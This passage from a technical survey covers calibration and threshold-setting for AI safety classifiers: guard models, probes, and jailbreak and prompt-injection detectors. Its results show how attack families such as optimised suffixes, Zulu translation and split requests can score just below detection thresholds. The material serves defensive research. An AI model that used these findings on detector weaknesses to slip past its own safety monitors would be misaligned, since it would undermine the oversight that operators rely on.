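The theorem requires accurate probabilities, which a small model may be unable to produce. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) criticise the two-step procedure for this reason in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*. They show that with two features, the best linear classifier for an F-measure can have a very different orientation from one trained to maximise the margin. Moving the threshold can't correct this difference, because it shifts the boundary without rotating it.

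In an example from Mackey and colleagues, one text in ten is positive, and the data form several clusters that no straight line can separate well. At 90% recall, logistic regression with an adjusted threshold has a precision of 0.13, barely better than the 0.10 from flagging everything, and an FPR of about 67%. A linear classifier trained for this recall has a precision of 0.37 and an FPR of about 17%. The example is constructed, but a linear probe is also restricted to a linear boundary.

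The benefit also seems to be larger when positives are rare. Kumar and colleagues trained linear models to optimize precision at recalls between 95% and 100%, a range that would suit the first stage of a cascade. The scores below are the average precision in that range.

| Data set | Share of positives | Cross-entropy | Trained for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 4% | 15.1 | 23.0 |
| IJCNN1 | 9.7% | 21.2 | 27.3 |
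| Adult | 24% | 39.7 | 40.3 |
| Communities and Crime | 30% | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Spam | 39% | 71.5 | 73.5 |

Positives were rare in the first data set, but the training half still had about 400, and each training step used all of them. On Communities and Crime, which has only 1,994 examples, direct training improved results on the training data but not on the test data.

Overfitting of this kind is a serious risk at very low FPRs. With 10,000 harmless texts and an FPR of 0.1%, only ten texts score above the threshold. A flexible network can learn to recognise those ten and lower their scores, which improves the training result without improving performance on new traffic. Training on more harmless texts, which are usually easy to collect, reduces this risk. With a million, about 1,000 would score above the threshold.

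### Batches with too few relevant texts

Cross-entropy is an average over texts, so a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. This is not generally true of F1, precision or quantiles, which are not averages over texts. Suppose a classifier catches the only harmful text in one batch with no false alarms, then raises one false alarm in a second batch that has no harmful texts. The F1 scores of the two batches are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but the F1 of the combined batches is 0.67.

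Small batches also often contain none of the texts that matter. If one text in 1,000 is harmful, 60% of random batches of 512 contain no harmful text. An FPR cap of 0.1% causes the same problem with harmless texts, since 60% of batches with 512 harmless texts have none above the correct threshold. A quantile computed from such a batch is too low, and the gradient of the soft FPR is close to zero when the slope is steep.

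Mackey and colleagues suggest drawing a separate batch from the rare class, so that each training step includes enough of its texts. This works for the TPR and FPR because each depends on only one class. Precision and F1 also depend on the proportion of harmful texts, so the developer has to weight the texts to match their real proportions. If half of a batch is harmful but only 1% of traffic is, each harmless text has to count 99 times as much as a harmful one.

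Larger batches are the more general remedy. Patel and colleagues used batches nearly as large as the whole training set, with an implementation that works around hardware memory limits. Large batches are much easier to use with probes, because a developer can compute the activations once and store them. At 8,000 activations per text, 10,000 texts take about 320 megabytes, so every training step can use all of them. Probes are also the best candidates for direct training, because restricted models like these have the most to gain from it.

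Safety developers don't appear to have trained any guard model or probe published in 2025 or 2026 directly for a fixed FPR or precision, though companies may do so without announcing it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) follows the typical approach of choosing the threshold only after training. It uses the threshold that maximises TPR minus FPR, which would give an FPR of 16% for the two bell curves.

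The evidence for direct training comes mainly from images and small tabular data sets, at FPRs of 1% or more. A developer who wants to try it can start from a probe trained with cross-entropy, continue training with the direct objective, and compare the two probes at the same FPR on fresh texts. At an FPR of 0.1%, this comparison needs a large sample, since 10,000 harmless texts would produce only about ten false alarms per probe.

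## Checking and correcting the probabilities

The two-step procedure of Koyejo and colleagues works only if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the texts it scores 0.8 are harmful, about 10% of those it scores 0.1 are harmful, and so on for every score. A calibrated classifier can still be useless. If 1% of all texts are harmful, a classifier that scores every text 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones.

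### Reliability diagrams and ECE

To draw a reliability diagram, a developer sorts held-out texts into bins by score and plots the share of harmful texts in each bin against the bin's average score. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of texts in it:

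ECE = sum over bins of (texts in bin / all texts) · |share harmful − average score|

Here is an example with 1,000 texts and three bins.

| Score | Texts | Average score | Share harmful | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 900 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.007 |

The ECE is low, at 3.2%, but in the top bin, where a filter would do most of its blocking, the scores predict that 95% of texts are harmful and only 60% are. This bin has the largest gap, yet it adds the least to the ECE because it contains so few texts. If a filter flags 0.1% of traffic, the flagged texts can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the ECE, however wrong their scores are. A developer who needs accurate scores in that region has to check them separately, by labelling a few hundred texts that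 score near or above the threshold.

The ECE also depends on the bins. Suppose half the texts in a bin score 0.7 and are 90% harmful, while the other half score 0.9 and are 70% harmful. Both averages are 0.8, so the gap is 0, but splitting the bin reveals two gaps of 0.2 (20 points). Very narrow bins can hold so few texts that gaps appear by chance. In a bin of ten texts that all score 0.8, even a perfectly calibrated classifier shows an average gap of about 10 points. With enough texts, the choice of bins matters less. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general language models as moderators on about 1,400 texts, and switching from bins of equal width to bins with equal numbers of texts changed no model's ECE by more than 0.3 points.

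Most studies of guard models, including Hu's, compute the ECE from confidence, the probability that the model gives to its own verdict. They group verdicts into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts. A harmless verdict at a score of 0.05 and a harmful one at 0.95 both have a confidence of 0.95, so they fall into the same bin, where their errors can cancel out. This ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a separate measure of overconfidence, average confidence minus accuracy.

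Hu computed the ECE separately for each class. For Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of the harmless texts, the ECE was 3% on harmful texts and 73% on harmless ones. Separating the classes shows the direction of the errors but exaggerates the miscalibration. If a calibrated classifier scores a group of texts 0.8, its verdict is right for every harmful text in the group and wrong for every harmless one, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 80 points.

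### What each training choice does to the scores

Each loss has an ideal score for a text with a given probability of harm, and the formulas from the earlier sections show how far the score is from that probability.

| Training choice | Ideal score, 1% harmful | Ideal score, 90% harmful | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.90 | None in theory, a temperature in practice |
| Hinge loss | 0.27 | 0.73 | Cannot recover the probabilities |
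| Focal loss, g = 2 | 0.15 | 0.69 | Multiply the logit by about 2.7 |
| Label smoothing, 5% | 0.06 | 0.86 | Subtract 0.05 from the score, then divide by 0.9 |
| Class weights, 100 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.999 | Subtract 4.6 from the logit |
| Soft labels | The larger classifier's average score | The same | Calibrate the larger classifier first |
| Loss for one operating point | Undetermined | Undetermined | Fit a new curve on held-out texts |

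The true probabilities minimize expected cross-entropy, but long training can make a classifier overconfident. Once a network classifies every training text correctly, it can lower its training cross-entropy further by doubling all its logits. This changes no decisions but moves every score closer to 0 or 1. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of new texts and gives each of them a logit of 3 or −3, which means 95% confidence. If more training doubles the logits, its confidence rises to 99.8% while its accuracy stays at 95%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that miscalibration grew even as classification errors fell, and linked it to model capacity, normalization and regularization.

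The focal loss errs in the other direction, giving probabilities too close to 50%, but for g = 2, multiplying the logit by 2.7 recovers the ideal probability to within about a percentage point. Hinge loss scores can't be corrected this way, because texts with very different chances of harm share the same ideal logit.

Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 1 − δ and δ, which has the same effect on the ideal score as flipping a share δ of the labels at random. For a text with a chance η of harm, the ideal score becomes δ + (1 − 2δ)η. With δ = 5%, a text with a 1% chance of harm should score 0.059 and one with a 0.01% chance should score 0.0501. Texts keep the same order, but small errors in the score now hide the differences between low probabilities, which makes label smoothing a poor choice for a classifier that has to work where harm is rare.

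Soft labels are a larger classifier's scores, used as training targets for a smaller one. Cross-entropy is lowest when the smaller classifier reproduces the average target, so training also teaches it the larger one's overconfidence. If the larger classifier gives a kind of text a score of 0.99 when only 80% of such texts are harmful, the smaller one learns to score it 0.99 too.

Many losses for one operating point depend only on z − t, the logit minus the threshold. Adding 5 to every logit and to the threshold leaves such a loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine what the sigmoid score means. The developer can then use Platt scaling, which fits b and c in σ(bz + c) to held-out labels by ordinary logistic regression.

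These are properties of ideal scores, and it's hard to say how much each one matters in real guard models. Public guard models differ in data, size and loss at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the loss. Other parts of training matter too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guard models to be robust to paraphrases also improved their calibration.

### The 2024 measurements

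Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 data sets. They regard an ECE above 10% as poor. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts, for the open model WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, for MD-Judge. Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, and most models missed harmful texts more often than they flagged harmless ones. The ECE also varied with the model that wrote the response. For the original Llama Guard, it was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar.

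On adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude from this that a classifier can have a good F1 but unreliable confidence. If both figures come from the same set of verdicts, though, overconfidence can't be the main cause of the high ECE. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. In an overconfident bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy is never larger than the share of wrong verdicts, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. The other 21 points or more come from correct verdicts with too little confidence.

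#### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T, so the score becomes σ(z/T). The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled texts. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5 and corrects overconfidence. In the doubled-logits example, T = 2 restores the 95%.

Contextual calibration needs no labels. It runs the guard model on an input without content, such as a single space, and divides the probability of each verdict on a text by the probability of the same verdict on that input. Once the results are rescaled to sum to 1, this is the same as subtracting the contentless input's logit from the text's logit. Llama Guard 2 assigns a single space a 98.9% probability of being safe, which is a logit of −4.5 for "unsafe", so the method adds 4.5 to the model's logit for every prompt.

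Liu and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on XSTest, a small set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, and applied it to all the other data. The table shows some of the resulting ECEs, in percent.

| | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
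| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |
| Six models, adversarial prompts | 50.8 | 49.1 | 43.9 |

They recommend contextual calibration for prompts and temperature scaling for responses, but the gains on ordinary prompts are small, at three points or less. On responses, temperature scaling helped eight of the nine models, while contextual calibration made seven of them worse. This is unsurprising, since a model's rating of a blank input may not measure its bias on real ones. For example, WildGuard rates a space 99.5% safe, so contextual calibration adds 5.3 to its logits, which evidently overcorrects.

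Much of the weakness of temperature scaling came from the texts used to fit it. When Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on 100 texts from the WildGuard training set, Llama Guard's ECE on the test prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% when they fitted it on XSTest.

Hu got much better results by fitting the temperature on one random half of a pool and testing it on the other half. All six general language models were overconfident, with best temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Fitting one temperature per model cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE fell from 36.8% to 11.8% and Mistral-7B's from 19.8% to 3.5%. The two experiments suggest that a temperature transfers badly to other kinds of text, so a developer should fit it on recent traffic and refit it when the traffic changes.

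### Newer guard models

Calibration has not clearly improved since 2024. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models on seven data sets. The table gives averages for six of them, with cross-entropy in nats.

| Guard model | Release | ECE | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2024 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 2024 | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 2024 | 12.6% | 0.50 |
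| Llama Guard 4 12B | 2025 | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 2025 | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 2026 | 8.8% | 0.33 |

Llama Guard 4 has a higher ECE than its predecessor, and Qwen3Guard, the best of the 13 at ranking texts, has an even higher ECE. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's cross-entropy is more than three times as high. This is probably because it gives some texts wrong scores very close to 0 or 1, which cross-entropy penalises heavily. A classifier that scored every text 0.5 would have a cross-entropy of 0.69, which is lower than Llama Guard 4's, so Llama Guard 4's raw scores are worse as probabilities than a constant 0.5.

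Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard themselves, so its lead needs independent confirmation. The model hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. Its logit is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. Every hidden word contributes to the logit, so a single alarming phrase is less likely to push the score to an extreme.

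In Hu's tests, dedicated guard models were better calibrated on average than general language models. The four guards had ECEs between 7.6% and 17.8%, while the general models averaged 20.5% on the same texts. Some guards had trained on data that overlapped with the test sets, but the guards' average was still 13% when those cases were excluded.

#### Guard models that reason first

Reasoning before the verdict tends to push the score to an extreme. By the time the model writes "unsafe", its reasoning has usually already reached that conclusion, so the probability of the word reflects the reasoning more than any earlier doubt. In one example from *Reasoning's Razor*, the model gave a harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. This makes detection much worse at a strict threshold. At an FPR of 1%, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B caught 40.0% of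 harmful texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found the same problem in a text-and-image guard that reasons before it answers. Almost all of that guard's scores (99.8%) were at 0 or 1. Na's own guard, which gives a score without reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%, and scaling by a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%. The comparison included only one reasoning guard, and the two guards also differ in base model and loss, so the gap in calibration can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

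The effect of reasoning on the ECE is less consistent. Hu measured an ECE of 10.9% for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason and 36.8% for the ordinary version. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), the ECE of the same 8B model rose from 4.4% without reasoning to 10.4% with a little reasoning, then fell to 1.5% with a lot. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning made the answer probabilities of vision-language models less calibrated in most settings. It also found that the share of repeated samples that agree on the answer was a better measure for these models, and that reasoning improved this measure in all 16 comparisons.

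A classifier's ECE can fall while its recall at low FPRs also falls. Suppose a reasoning guard is right 97% of the time and gives every verdict with 99% confidence. Its ECE is only 2%, but its false alarms have the same score as its correct flags, so no threshold can remove the false alarms without also removing the correct flags. Temperature scaling can't help, because it keeps equal scores equal.

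Asking a model to state its confidence as a number has a similar trade-off. For all six of Hu's general models, stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities but worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. In *Reasoning's Razor*, classifiers that used stated confidence caught nothing at an FPR of 1% on several data sets.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

All these measurements describe calibration on test sets, where harmful texts are far more common than in real traffic. Half of Hu's texts, for example, were harmful. A classifier perfectly calibrated on such a mixture gives scores that are much too high in deployment, which can be corrected with Bayes' rule.

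Write p for the share of harmful texts in training and p′ for the share in deployment. The odds that a text is harmful are the ratio f₁/f₀ of its density among harmful and harmless texts, multiplied by the odds of harm in general. Only the second factor changes with the base rate. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the corrected logit is

z′ = z + ln(p′/(1 − p′)) − ln(p/(1 − p))

Suppose half of the training texts are harmful, but only one text in 10,000 is harmful in deployment. The last term is then 0 and the middle term is ln(1/9,999), or about −9.2, so every logit falls by about 9.2.

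| Score on balanced data | Logit | Corrected logit | Probability of harm in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −9.2 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | −7.0 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0 | 50% |

A score of 0.99 therefore means a probability of about 1%. For a model trained with class weights, the developer also has to subtract the constant that the weights added.

Overconfidence needs correcting before the logit is shifted for the new base rate, because the developer fitted the temperature on data with the old one. Suppose the classifier needs a temperature of 2 on balanced data, the shift is −9.2, and a text has a logit of 4.6. Dividing first gives 2.3, and the shift then gives −6.9, a probability of 0.1%. Shifting first and then dividing gives −2.3, a probability of 9%, which is about 90 times too high.

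The formula assumes that both harmful and harmless texts in deployment resemble those in training, which is often false. If many harmless texts in the training set look dangerous but few in real traffic do, a smaller share of harmless texts will score high in traffic than in training, and the corrected probability for high-scoring texts will be too low. New attacks also change the harmful texts. The base rate is uncertain too, and a tenfold error in it moves every logit by 2.3. The correction gives a good first estimate, but only labelling a sample of high-scoring texts from real traffic can confirm it.

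### When calibration changes a decision

Temperature scaling keeps the texts in the same order, because z/T rises whenever z does, so the ROC curve and the AUROC don't change. A threshold set by quantile also flags the same texts as before. If the top 0.1% of harmless texts have logits above 6, then after scaling with T = 3 the same texts have logits above 2. Adding a constant to every logit, as contextual calibration and the base-rate correction do, also preserves the order. Unlike temperature scaling, it changes the decisions at a probability threshold of 0.5.

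A developer whose only goal is an FPR of 0.1% can thus skip calibration. So can one who sends the least confident verdicts to human reviewers, as long as the reviewers take a fixed share of the texts. When Hu removed the less confident half of the verdicts, the error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Temperature scaling can't narrow the difference between the models, which depends only on how well confidence ranks the errors.

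Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of texts only when one temperature applies to one logit. Separate temperatures for different languages can move a Spanish text above an English one that used to outrank it. For a model with three or more verdict labels, even a single temperature can change which of two texts has the higher probability of "unsafe".

Calibration does matter when the threshold is calculated from costs. In the earlier example with r = 100, the right threshold for a classifier trained on balanced data was a logit of 4.6. If that classifier is overconfident and needs T = 2, the right threshold on its raw logit is 9.2, and a developer who keeps 4.6 will flag far too many texts.

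Temperature scaling also matters when a system averages the logits of several classifiers. Suppose an overconfident classifier that needs T = 3 gives a text a logit of 6, and a calibrated one gives it −3. The raw average is 1.5, which favours flagging the text. After scaling, the logits are 2 and −3, and their average of −0.5 favours letting it pass. Without the correction, the most overconfident classifier has the most influence, whether or not it is the most accurate. Here temperature scaling does change the order of the combined scores, and therefore the system's ROC curve.

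Calibration matters most directly when people read the scores. A reviewer who sees "99% harmful" beside a text will probably look for reasons to confirm it. If the score comes from a classifier trained on balanced data, but only one text in 10,000 is harmful in actual use, about 99 of every 100 texts with that score are harmless.

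## Setting a single threshold from data

Setting a single threshold doesn't require gradients, because a program can find it by sorting the scores of a held-out sample. It is harder to decide what the threshold should achieve and to collect enough texts that resemble real traffic. The sample also has to be separate from the training texts. Classifiers tend to score harmless training texts lower than new harmless texts, so a threshold set on the training texts would be too low.

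### Three rules

The quantile rule suits a developer with a fixed maximum false-alarm rate. The developer collects harmless texts, scores them and sets the threshold t so that the share scoring above it equals that rate. With 10,000 texts and a maximum rate of 0.1%, ten texts may score above t, so t is the eleventh-highest score. The rule needs neither harmful texts nor calibrated probabilities.

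The cost rule suits a developer who can put a number on how bad each kind of error is and whose classifier gives calibrated probabilities. The filter flags a text if its probability of harm is above C₀/(C₀ + C₁), the value α from the discussion of unequal costs. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false flag, this threshold is about 0.001. The developer needs no sample to set it, but the classifier's probabilities must be accurate near 0.001. Checking this takes many labelled texts, because only about ten in 10,000 texts with that score should be harmful.

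The cost rule puts no limit on the FPR. For the two bell curves from the first section, with one harmful exchange in 10,000, the best logit threshold at these costs is 2.15. At that threshold the filter catches 44% of harmful exchanges and flags 1.6% of harmless ones, which is 44 catches and about 16,000 false flags per million exchanges. The stated costs justify this, since 44 catches are worth 44,000 false flags. A developer who finds that many false flags unacceptable should either revise the costs or respond to a flag with something milder than a refusal.

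A developer with labelled texts of both kinds can instead minimise a weighted error on validation data, which doesn't require calibrated probabilities. The program keeps the threshold with the lowest weighted sum of error rates. Kramár and colleagues did this for their Gemini probes. They gave a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Only two of their nine error rates had validation data, the FPR on short ordinary prompts and the miss rate on short attacks. The threshold therefore minimised

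50 · FPR + 5 · (1 − TPR)

Lowering it was worthwhile only if each extra percentage point of false positives prevented at least ten points of misses.

Because these weights apply to rates, how much a miss counts relative to a false flag depends on how rare attacks are. A miss counts as much as 1,000 false flags if one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, but only about ten if one in 100 is. Minimizing the weighted error also doesn't hold the FPR at a set value. Kramár and colleagues deliberately tested on a different kind of traffic, with coding prompts in the test set and other prompts in the validation set. Their 13 probes had FPRs between 0.1% and 1.9% on the short ordinary prompts in the test set.

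### What a good AUROC is worth at a strict threshold

For the two bell curves, whose AUROC is 0.92, the quantile rule gives these operating points:

| FPR | Threshold t | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 76% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 4% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, the filter misses about six out of seven harmful texts.

### How far the false-positive rate can stray

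The quantile rule gives the right FPR on the sample, but the FPR on new texts will differ. Suppose a developer has 200 harmless texts and a budget of 5%, so ten texts score above t. Even if new texts come from the same source, the true FPR exceeds 5% in 58% of such samples, and it lies between 3.1% and 8.3% in 90% of them.

With 10,000 texts, the range narrows to between 4.7% and 5.4%. But at a budget of 0.1%, 10,000 texts again leave only ten above t, and the true FPR can easily be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.17%. The precision of the FPR estimate depends mainly on how many texts score above the threshold.

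In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) used the same two bell curves to demonstrate the problem. They simulated 1,000 data sets and set a threshold on each for an FPR of at most 5%. For about half of the thresholds, the true FPR exceeded 5%. Averaging the FPR over five parts of the data, as in cross-validation, didn't help.

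Showing that a filter meets a strict FPR budget takes more texts than setting its threshold does. A filter with a true FPR of exactly 0.1% flags none of n harmless texts with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 2,995. If a filter flags none of about 3,000 new harmless texts, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that its FPR is below 0.1%. If it flags one text, the developer needs about 4,700, and if it flags two, about 6,300. Even a filter with half the permitted FPR has only a 22% chance of flagging none of 3,000 texts.

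### Guarantees for a finite sample

A developer can build a safety margin into the threshold. The method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) limits the average error. *CARE* (2026), which applies it to medical summaries, gives a simple formula. For false alarms, the rule chooses the lowest t that satisfies

(flags in the sample + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ budget

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next text as a false alarm. With 200 texts and a budget of 5%, the rule allows nine flags, because 10/201 is just under 5%.

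The proof for this case is short. With nine flags allowed, t is the tenth-highest score in the sample, so the filter flags a new harmless text only if it ranks among the top ten of all 201. If the new text is equally likely to take any rank, the chance that it is flagged is at most 10/201. Statisticians call the underlying assumption exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the texts arrived carries no information. This holds when the texts are drawn independently from one unchanging source.

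*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this guarantee is an average over both the new text and the sample. A developer has only one sample, which may be unlucky.

The umbrella algorithm of Tong and colleagues limits the chance of an unlucky sample. Suppose k of the n harmless texts score above t, and let b be the budget. Then the chance that the true FPR exceeds b is at most

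sum over i from 0 to k of (n choose i) · bⁱ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

This sum is the probability of getting k or fewer flags if each text had a chance b of causing one. The algorithm picks the largest k that keeps the sum below a chosen tolerance, such as 5%. For 200 texts and a budget b of 5%, the sum is 2.6% at k = 4 and 6.2% at k = 5, so with a 5% tolerance the algorithm allows four flags.

| Rule (200 texts, 5% budget) | Flags allowed | Average true FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 5% |
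|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 10 | 5.5% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 5.0% | 45% |
| Umbrella algorithm | 4 | 2.5% | 2.6% |

The stronger guarantee lowers recall. At an FPR of 2.5%, the bell-curve classifier catches 52% of harmful texts, compared with 64% at 5%. The drop is smaller with a larger sample. With 10,000 texts, the umbrella algorithm allows about 460 flags, or 4.6% of the sample.

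Both methods also need a minimum number of harmless texts. For a budget of 0.1%, conformal risk control needs at least 999, and the umbrella algorithm needs at least 2,995 at a tolerance of 5%. At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the highest score in the sample.

#### Limits of the guarantees

The conformal guarantee requires a loss that can only fall as the threshold rises. False alarms meet this condition, but precision and F1 can move in either direction. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that for some losses that can move both ways, the average error can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory by showing that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one text in the sample hardly changes the result.

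Wrong labels are a more practical concern. Suppose 20 of 10,000 texts labeled harmless are actually harmful and have the highest scores. A budget of 0.1% allows ten flags, so the threshold will be too high and will miss at least ten of the 20. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) finds that label noise makes the umbrella algorithm too conservative, and gives a version that chooses a lower threshold. A simpler fix is to have people recheck the highest-scoring texts in the sample, which at this budget means only a few dozen.

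#### Recent uses on language-model classifiers

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) applied a conformal threshold to classifiers that screen emails. For Claude Sonnet 4, the threshold reduced the FPR from 4.0% to 0.8% and recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. The language models' scores took only 10 or 11 different values, which leaves about a dozen possible operating points. With so few, a developer often has to accept an FPR well below the budget and lose recall that a finer score would have kept.

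Some guardrails return only a verdict such as BLOCK or ALLOW. For these, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) adjusts the system prompt instead of a threshold. The method searches for a prompt that lets through as much harmless traffic as possible, with a statistical certificate that the missed-attack rate is below a set limit. A limit on missed attacks is harder to rely on than one on false alarms, because attackers change their methods when a filter blocks them, so future attacks are not exchangeable with those in the sample.

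### Thresholds set on the wrong texts

Harmless texts can also differ from the sample, and the choice of sample can matter more than its size. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a language model will read. It set the detectors' thresholds to give an FPR of 1% on harmless texts from one source, then applied them to attacks from another. One detector, ProtectAI-v2, missed between 14% and 95% of the same jailbreak attacks, depending on which harmless texts were used to set its threshold.

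*SpecGuard* (2026) describes the same problem in a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The normal score varied with the task, but the detector still separated clean inputs from triggered ones. *SpecGuard* therefore recommends setting a new threshold on representative traffic instead of training a new detector for each task.

Choosing a threshold on a small test set can make a classifier look better than it is. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) reported an F1 of 0.92 for a group of small networks that detect attacks, compared with 0.77 at the default threshold of 0.5. They got the higher figure by trying many thresholds on the same 50 texts and keeping the best result, and they acknowledge that some information about these texts had leaked into training. On 200 fresh prompts the best F1 was 0.71, even though they again chose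 the threshold on the test prompts. At that threshold the networks flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. The reported rates imply equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.67. Neves and colleagues warn against tuning a threshold on the final test set.

### *Beyond AUROC*: jailbreak detectors on real prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, examined what happens when developers set thresholds on curated prompts and then apply them to real users. They tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, along with one that reads only the text:

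- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts.
- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces with those of safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- The linear probe is a logistic regression trained on MTK's reference prompts.
- Windowed perplexity looks for improbable sequences of words in the text.

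The protected models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, all small and released in 2023 or 2024. The attacks came from 12 families, including optimised suffixes, persuasive paraphrases, translation into Zulu and requests split into harmless-looking parts.

#### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold to give an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 harmless ToxicChat prompts that real users wrote.

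| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The small sample explains only part of this. Chance in drawing both the 200 prompts and the 500 could plausibly produce an FPR of up to about 9%, but most of the results are higher. For MTK, thresholds set on equally small samples from ToxicChat also gave lower FPRs than the Dolly threshold did. On WildChat, the FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

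The reference prompts for MTK and the linear probe include 300 from Dolly, so both methods give other Dolly prompts especially low harmfulness scores. Tehabsim and colleagues made sure no prompt appeared in both sets, but this doesn't prevent the problem when the prompts come from the same source.

#### Families just below the threshold

Setting the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's FPR on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. The higher threshold also lowered TPR. On Llama-2, for example, MTK's average TPR over the 12 families dropped from 97% to 57%. TPR also varied widely between families.

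| Attack family | Model | MTK's AUROC | MTK's TPR at a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved templates | Llama-3 | 0.984 | 95.6% |
| Evolved templates | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Split requests | Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| Translation into Zulu | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Optimised suffix | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Optimised suffix | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |

An attack family can have a high AUROC and almost no detection if its scores cluster just below the threshold. If every attack scored higher than exactly 92% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold with an FPR of 5% would catch none of the attacks. If the attack and harmless scores followed two bell curves with the same AUROC, that threshold would catch 64% of the attacks. The suffix attacks on Llama-2 came close to the first case. MTK caught 11% of them at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

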